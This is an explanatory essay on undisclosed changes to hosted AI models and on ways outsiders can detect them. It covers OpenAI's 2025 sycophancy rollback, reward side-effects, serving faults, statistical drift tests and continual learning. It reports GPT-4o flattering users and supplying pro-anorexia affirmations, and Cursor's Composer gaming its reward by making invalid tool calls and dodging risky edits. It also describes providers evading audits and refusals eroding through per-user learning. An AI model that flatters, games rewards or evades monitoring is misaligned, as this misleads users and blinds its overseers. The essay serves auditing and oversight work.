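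OpenAI is closing its version of this service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which is due on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may move to other providers with similar checks, while others may fine-tune an open model themselves.

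Nobody can impose the checks on a model whose weights are already public. Whoever downloads it chooses the data and the training method, and can use the result without testing it. The developer cannot recall the copies. A site such as Hugging Face could test the versions people upload, but not the versions they keep private.

Before release, developers of open models can still try to make refusals harder to remove. Vaccine, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training to help its refusals withstand later shifts in those activations. According to Peng's group, models protected at this stage remain vulnerable to later fine-tuning.

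## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and other unannounced changes

Providers also change their own models, often without changing the name, so customers depend on the provider's release tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days even though it had done well in its release tests.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a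 Genius!*, ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

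OpenAI did describe the update in its *Model Release Notes*, where the entry for 25 April lists better saving of memories, better problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected users to notice little difference, and that the entry had contained too little information about the changes.

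### How the update passed

OpenAI builds an update like this by testing many small training adjustments separately, combining them in one model and testing that model again. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which uses combined scores from several reward signals. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

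Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

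| Weights on the signals | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 60%, both new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one when either new signal is added alone. A developer who tested the signals separately would therefore approve both, even though adding them together makes training favour flattery.

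Testing the combined model would reveal this only if a test measured flattery. OpenAI tested the combined model, and its evaluations of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process, and no release test tracked sycophancy.

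OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings, so the trial was a poor check for this fault.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they described its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because it gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

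Belrose had asked critics for a specific reason to think that an update could harm alignment without anyone noticing during training and evaluation. This case provides one, because no test measured the trait that went wrong and the tests of ability did not reveal the problem. It also supports her point about restoring earlier versions, since OpenAI had kept the old model and ran every copy of it in ChatGPT.

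### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

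OpenAI has partly kept its promise about announcements. The release notes now cover quite small changes, such as a March 2026 update that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…". But the entries for the Instant updates between February and May 2026 describe improvements and list no known limitations.

Release notes are less informative about blocked launches, because a company would not normally list a model it decided not to release. They do show that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

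On 29 October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. The update covered people on the free and cheapest plans and people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limits. An auditor who tested GPT-6 through a Plus account would therefore have tested a different version from the one that free users had.

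### A rewarded style that spread

OpenAI described a less harmful case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming, but after GPT-5.4 users and staff noticed a larger one, and OpenAI investigated again.

ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy answers as in others. OpenAI traced this to a reward signal it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

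OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as training went on, the model also mentioned the creatures more often without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning spread the habit, and that reusing the model's own answers as training examples could then strengthen it. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

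OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Staff noticed this when they first tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. The habit returns when Codex runs without that instruction, so the weights still contain it.

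The goblin mentions did little harm and were easy to count. If a reward meant for one setting had spread a subtler habit, such as overconfidence in medical answers, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find it. Because habits can spread this way, it is risky to test a new personality or product feature only in the setting used to train it.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

In the early debate about unannounced changes, people mostly asked whether GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. Some of the results for GPT-4 were:

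| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing text that was not code | 52% | 70% |
| Direct answers to sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| Direct answers to the same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Answers to opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Correct answers on a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

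The first row attracted much of the attention. The researchers had given the model 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The June version usually wrapped its code in the quotation marks that chat windows use to format code, so a program that ran the reply directly would fail.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. Developers build a model's abilities in pre-training, which is expensive and not repeated for each update, and then adjust its behaviour with cheap, frequent fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the paper had not checked whether the code was correct. The later version of the paper did, and the June code was better once the extra marks were removed (second row of the table), which supports them.

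Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised a maths test that asked whether numbers were prime, which at first used only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the calculation. On a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The March version therefore did more than guess, at least on these numbers, which included many composites with small factors, such as even numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any composite with a factor below 30. The June version usually answered without writing out any steps, so it may have kept the skill without using it.

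Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction matters to inspectors. An old result may remain a good guide to what a model can do when prompted skilfully, as long as the update leaves pre-training alone, but it is a poor guide to how the model will respond to an ordinary user. Between March and June, GPT-4 became more cautious about sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 went from answering 2% of them to 8%. These percentages come from only 100 questions, but someone relying on the March results in June would have overestimated how often GPT-4 answered such questions and underestimated how often GPT-3.5 did.

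Some of the differences between versions could be random, since the models do not always give the same answer twice. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7%, but the two versions' answers differed from each other on 27%. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measurements had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

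### Faults in serving the model

Behaviour can also change when the weights stay the same. A provider needs software to send each request to a suitable machine, run the calculation and choose the next token from the probabilities that the model produces. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this software that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025:

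- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
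- Also in late August, new code exposed a fault in the software that picks out the most probable tokens. Sometimes it discarded the best one. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, discarding it leaves the answer to the other 10%.

About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so an auditor who tested the model through Google would almost certainly have missed the fault.

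Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials with small groups had not detected the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. This would help detect such faults, which laboratory tests of the weights cannot find.

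OpenAI has had serving problems too. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem in two settings. By mistake it also shortened the "Extended" setting, which users choose for hard problems. It restored that setting on 4 February, and the release notes record the January change only in an entry from that date. In September, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, the company fixed a fault in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

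### What a dated snapshot guarantees

Customers who build on OpenAI's models can often request a snapshot, a version with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI can point a name without a date to a newer version at any time. The *Backward compatibility* section of OpenAI's API reference classes changes in behaviour between snapshots as compatible changes that customers should expect. It recommends choosing a fixed version and running one's own evaluations. Running evaluations has become a little harder because OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would discontinue its own evaluation platform.

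A dated snapshot protects a customer against planned updates. If a hospital tests one in March, the provider should not replace it with a newer version in April. But the software that runs the weights can still change, so a fault like Anthropic's can affect a snapshot as easily as any other model.

Some models have no dated snapshots, and people who use ChatGPT directly cannot choose a snapshot. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for dated snapshots of the GPT-5 chat model so that the version used in published research would remain available after the model changed. OpenAI introduced the name "chat-latest" in May 2026 for the model that ChatGPT was using, and by 7 October had switched it to a newer version three times. OpenAI tells customers that it will keep doing this and recommends other models for products.

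Unannounced changes can also affect research results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, though the model behind that name could change. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

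Snapshots also expire. A deprecation policy gives customers notice and usually a suggested replacement, but no assurance that the replacement will behave the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down four speech-transcription models. ChatGPT users get less notice. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February. GPT-5.6 Sol was released in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December, after five and a half months. An independent safety study that began at its release and took half a year would finish after that retirement. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, which made research on them hard to reproduce.

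Customers also have to trust that a snapshot is fixed. In *Model comparison pages*, another forum thread, a developer accused OpenAI of making "stealth changes" to versioned models for almost two years. The developer offered no proof, and a serving fault could look the same to a customer. Without access to the weights, an outsider can investigate such a complaint only by using statistical tests to compare the model's answers over time.

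## Detecting from outside that a hosted model has changed

Suppose an outside auditor tests a hosted model in March and finds that it gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of dangerous requests. In June the service has the same name, but the auditor can only send it questions and read the answers, and cannot see whether the weights have changed. Repeating one question isn't enough to tell, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

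The provider's own labels are of little help. OpenAI has returned a code with its answers, called the system fingerprint, which should identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37, for a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, to 223, for the undated GPT-4.1. The codes depend on hardware and serving software as well as weights, so a new code does not show that the weights changed. A customer who re-ran an evaluation at every new code would be re-running it almost constantly. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

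### Comparing two samples of answers

Because single answers vary, an outsider has to compare a sample of old answers with a sample of new ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a way to do this with few answers:

1. Send the model 25 prompts, ten times each, and save the answers. The researchers asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages, up to 50 tokens long.
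2. Do the same again later.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token. Average this count over pairs of old answers (A), pairs of new answers (B) and mixed pairs (C), and compute the distance A + B − 2C.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recompute the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the model's answers have changed.

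For example, if two old answers agree at 12 positions on average, two new answers also agree at 12, and an old and a new answer agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models that they had altered by rounding the weights or adding a watermark to the output, and its median detection rate was 77.4%. It also worked when the prompts were unrelated to the update. After they fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time using the Wikipedia prompts. An outsider therefore does not have to guess the subject of an update, but a result of "no change" is weak evidence because the test misses many real changes.

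"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in summer 2024, of 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) through which nine companies sold access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. This comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama. For a closed model, the only reference is the provider's own earlier answers, so an auditor who saved none at the time of the inspection cannot run the test.

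In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measurement and far more text. They reduced each answer to one number, such as its word count, and compared the old and new answers with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old answers and 47% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 0.07.

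A provider might switch models while the tester is still collecting answers, so that both samples are mixtures of the two models' answers. In a test of this case with 11,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts detected a difference of 3 percentage points between the mixtures 97% of the time, but never a difference of 2 points. This is good sensitivity, though the two models were old OpenAI ones whose answers may have differed more than those of successive versions today.

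### Tests that need one token

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of these probabilities. The values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's, so the test averages each token's value over several requests. If the average for one token moves from −0.50 to −0.80 and for another from −2.00 to −1.90, the test statistic is the mean size of the two changes, (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. As before, shuffling the results between the earlier and later samples shows whether chance could explain a difference this large.

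This method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning in small open models. Adapters were much harder to detect with every method tested. In one small Qwen model, a single training step moved the weights about 3,000 times less with an adapter than with ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter could therefore change a model's behaviour without being detected.

Most services do not return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

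*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes using "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the reply. The test sets the temperature T, which controls how random the model's choices are, as low as possible. If a small update puts one token ahead of the other by 0.01 in the model's scores, the odds between them become e^(0.01/T). At T = 1 that is about 50.2% to 49.8%, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.001 it is 22,000 to 1, so a model that used to alternate between the two tokens now almost always gives the same one.

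A tester can find border inputs by trial and error, sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and Lalanne's group needed fewer than 1,500 requests to do this on most of the commercial services they tried. Three samples of a single border input are too few to show later whether the model has changed, because a fifty-fifty prompt gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time even on an unchanged model. The group uses five prompts, and the chance that all five do this on an unchanged model is only about one in 1,000.

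The costs below are for sampling once an hour for a year, at the prices the two groups assumed for GPT-4.1.

| Method | What it reads | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first token only | $2.20 |

The border-input method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token the model wrote.

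### What the field study found

Log-probability tracking is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues ran it hourly on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Of these suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability because the published weights stay the same. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but rates also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or roughly one per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

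The true number of changes could well be higher. Nobody outside the companies knew when changes had happened, so the researchers set a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They counted a change only when the test statistic was both at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0, which means the probabilities had typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. The one-step fine-tunes the method could detect in the laboratory would probably not meet that standard. Comparing each day only with the day before can also miss a slow drift.

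The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In a later trial, the border-input method detected 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who had evaluated the first model was then using the second under the old name.

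### Whether the change matters

An alarm from any of these tests means the distribution of outputs has changed, but the change may have nothing to do with safety. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance measured by their test and the difference in coding ability (R² = 0.39).

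A change of hardware can also set off an alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged a service run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. On another company's service, the monitor raised an alarm at nearly every check, so a real update would have been hard to pick out. The same model was completely stable on its developer's service.

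Repeated testing adds false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would flag an unchanged model about 438 times a year. To limit these alarms, Leshin and colleagues add up evidence over successive checks against one baseline and raise an alarm only when the total is large enough. This delays the detection of small changes. Their monitor detected a new model version or quantisation at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in temperature.

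A change in settings can also look like a change of model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test that customers could use to check whether a reseller serves the model it advertises. It asks five simple multiple-choice questions over 250 requests and compares the distribution of answers with that of a trusted service. The test cost no more than five cents for the models they priced. In trials with 16 known models, it distinguished models well, but for some models it also raised an alarm when only the settings had changed.

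To find out whether harmful behaviour has increased, the auditor has to measure that behaviour. Suppose harmful answers rise from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

answers from before the change and as many from after it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the same formula gives about 23,500.

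If each answer is 300 tokens long, 1,140 answers cost about $4 at the prices above, not counting grading. A one-token probe costs less than two thousandths of a cent, so one round of the behavioural test costs nearly as much as thirty years of hourly probes. That is affordable for one behaviour, but checking 100 behaviours every day would cost about $150,000 a year. It makes sense to run the probe all the time and the behavioural test after an alarm, as Chauvin and Le Merrer's group recommend. Since the probe can miss adapters, some behavioural tests should also run without an alarm.

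### Tests written by the customer

Customers have an advantage over general auditors because they know which behaviours they depend on. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that a customer write these down as a "production contract", group test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do, and refuse an update that fails any group. Its example is a company that uses a model to write database software and requires more than 95% of the code to pass its tests, every file in JSON, a common data format, to be valid, and no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in coding from hiding a loss in security.

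In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. Authentication and database code stayed stable across versions, while the JSON tasks often broke. In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. The failure could equally be chance, since a model that fails a test one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and do not know how many runs are enough.

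A customer can refuse an update only if the old version is still available. When a provider changes a service without notice, the customer's tests run after the change, and the customer can then only adjust its prompts or switch to a fallback model. The tests also cover only what the customer thought to include, so a company that checks only its JSON files will not notice if the model has become more willing to help with weapons.

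### What remains hidden

An outsider cannot tell from these tests whether a change was to the weights, the system prompt, a safety filter or the machines. The tests might well have detected the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but a new probability for the token after "x" would not have shown that the model had started to flatter people. Someone with the weights from before and after an update can look for what it taught the model, whereas an outsider has to guess which questions would reveal it.

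Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the version a tester sees may also depend on the region or type of account. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model, or train the new model to answer them as the old one did. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to recognise. According to the 2025 tracking study, a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that had failed to announce an update. That is plausible, but it depends on somebody detecting the deception.

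Ristea and Mavroudis suggest attestation as a stronger check. The provider would run the model on protected hardware that signs each answer together with a fingerprint of the weights and configuration. Any change to either would produce a different fingerprint, which an auditor could check without seeing the weights. But the provider has to agree to this and set it up honestly, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that AI services do not yet have the key-management systems attestation would need.

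## Models that learn while in use

Continual learning is learning that goes on after a model's release. A model that learned from every conversation could have new weights each time someone tested it, and perhaps different weights for each user. Outsiders can check a hosted model for changes by comparing its answers at two dates, but this works best if the provider changes the model only occasionally.

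*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by what changes as people use them. The last column of the table lists what an inspector could examine in each case.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | What an inspector can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | The released version, which is the same for everyone |
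| Learning within a conversation | The text in front of the model | Until the conversation ends | The transcript |
| Learning through stored notes | Files or a memory that the system reads later | Until someone deletes the notes | The notes, usually in plain language |
| Learning by weight change | The weights | Until a later update or a rollback | The new weights, if the provider saved them |

A system can combine several of these. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude customers' one-off fine-tunes and providers' new releases because someone has to decide to make them.

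Weight changes are the hardest to inspect because people can't read them as they can read notes. Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), writes that a provider can delete a harmful document from a system's memory but has no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from its weights. A weight change can also affect answers on any subject, as happened in emergent misalignment, and can make old probes and autoencoders out of date. Notes don't change the weights, though they can still change what the system does.

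### Copies that have met different users

Pacchiardi and colleagues write z(s,t) for a system's internal state after turn t of session s. The state can include the weights, the stored notes and the conversation so far. When an input x arrives, the system draws its answer from the distribution

p(· | z(s,t), x),

and the state then changes depending on the input, the answer and any feedback. In a frozen system z(s,t) always equals z(0,0), the state at release. In a learning system, the same question can have a different distribution of answers in every session.

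The state is too large to compare across systems, so a behavioural profile b(s,t) summarises it. The profile covers what the system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests (its propensities). A release test measures only b(0,0).

The harmful request from the earlier example has a compliance score of −4, and the model answers it once the score is above 0. If the system learns separately from each user, the score might rise by 0.1 whenever a user objects to a refusal and has a good reason. A security tester who makes one such objection a week will have a copy that complies after 41 weeks, while a novelist who never objects will still have a copy at −4. The release test was accurate for both copies on the first day, but a year later, testing the novelist's copy would not show that the security tester's copy complies. Barez describes refusals weakening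 in a similar way in an imaginary coding assistant. This can happen without an attacker, because a system that learns from user satisfaction is rewarded for giving in.

Testing every copy after every change would solve this, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn from each user. They propose evaluating trajectories instead. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated histories with ordinary users and attackers, pausing the learning at intervals to measure each copy's profile. They would then train a monitor on these histories to forecast how a deployed copy's profile will change. Their proposal is a more detailed version of Belrose's reply to Byrnes.

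The simulations can only support a statistical claim. If 300 simulated histories all end well, the true rate of bad endings is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence), provided the simulated users resemble the real ones. In a service where ten million users each have a copy that learns separately, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100,000 bad copies.

Forecasting may also fail because small differences can grow over time, as they do in long-range weather forecasts. Suppose the difference between two copies doubles with each session. A difference of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after ten sessions, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one or another depending on its history. Testing can then reveal a bad pattern but can't prove that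 there isn't one, however many histories turn out well. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't claim that learning systems must behave like this, but want evaluators to study current systems to find out whether they do.

Another suggestion is to design systems that are easier to forecast. For example, an update rule could shrink the differences between copies. If each session halved them, a difference of 1 would fall to about 0.001 after ten sessions. However, such a system would soon forget most of what it had learned about a particular user, which defeats much of the purpose of learning from that user. Other options are to limit how much experience a system accumulates, or to pause its learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

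### Retraining on what users do

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already trains models on its users' reactions. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

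0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. In live comparisons, Composer's edits were 2.28%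 more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

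Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain. This is a fair point about faults that users dislike or that staff measure, but it doesn't cover others. Many users seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update. Under Jain's simplified reward, a suggestion with a hidden security flaw earns the same 0.75 as a sound one if the programmer accepts it. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so rewarding such suggestions could have a similar effect. Nothing in Cursor's accounts suggests that this has happened, but they also mention no safety tests between checkpoints.

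Each Composer checkpoint is a separate release that many users share, so one test can cover all of its users. But at one release every five hours, 67 newer checkpoints could come out while an evaluator spent two weeks studying one. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would multiply the number of models to test.

### Weights that change while a model works

Byrnes exempted language models from his objection because they do not edit their weights while they work on an answer, but some experimental models do. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on the input it has just received. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes models with 3 billion parameters that keep learning to predict the next token as they read, which compresses the text into their weights. On a text of 128,000 tokens, they were 2.7 times as fast as models with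 ordinary attention.

Test-time training usually changes a model's weights only temporarily, so a provider can restore the original weights for the next user. Restoring them prevents changes from accumulating over months. But halfway through a long document, a probe's input still comes from a slightly different model than the one the probe was developed on.

Other systems keep what they learn. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data. The model lists some implications of a passage, and the researchers train an adapter on that list. They then test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text, and reward the model for lists that improve its score. After this training, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%.

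In another test of SEAL, a model with one billion parameters chose its own training settings for abstract puzzles. It solved them in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it learned to choose the settings. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), SEAL also lets the model choose only the data and the training settings, while the procedure that updates the weights stays fixed.

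SEAL has a problem similar to the inspector's. The reward for a list depends on the model's weights at the time, so scores from an earlier version could mislead the training of the current one. SEAL therefore collects new scores from each version.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a model had edited its own weights without training. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace that blocked ordinary training. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to compare its edited and unedited versions. Of the eight sessions that the researchers highlight, it submitted an edit in three and withdrew in five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

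Before the edits, the model failed many questions because it ran out of tokens, often while repeating itself. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The gain seems to come largely from finishing more answers, with little sign of new mathematical ability. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Smaller versions did worse. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter version added random noise to its weights and scored 0%.

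In an earlier session, the model had found a direction u that separated its finished answers from its unfinished ones, and weakened it slightly in one layer:

W ← W − 0.05·u·uᵀ·W.

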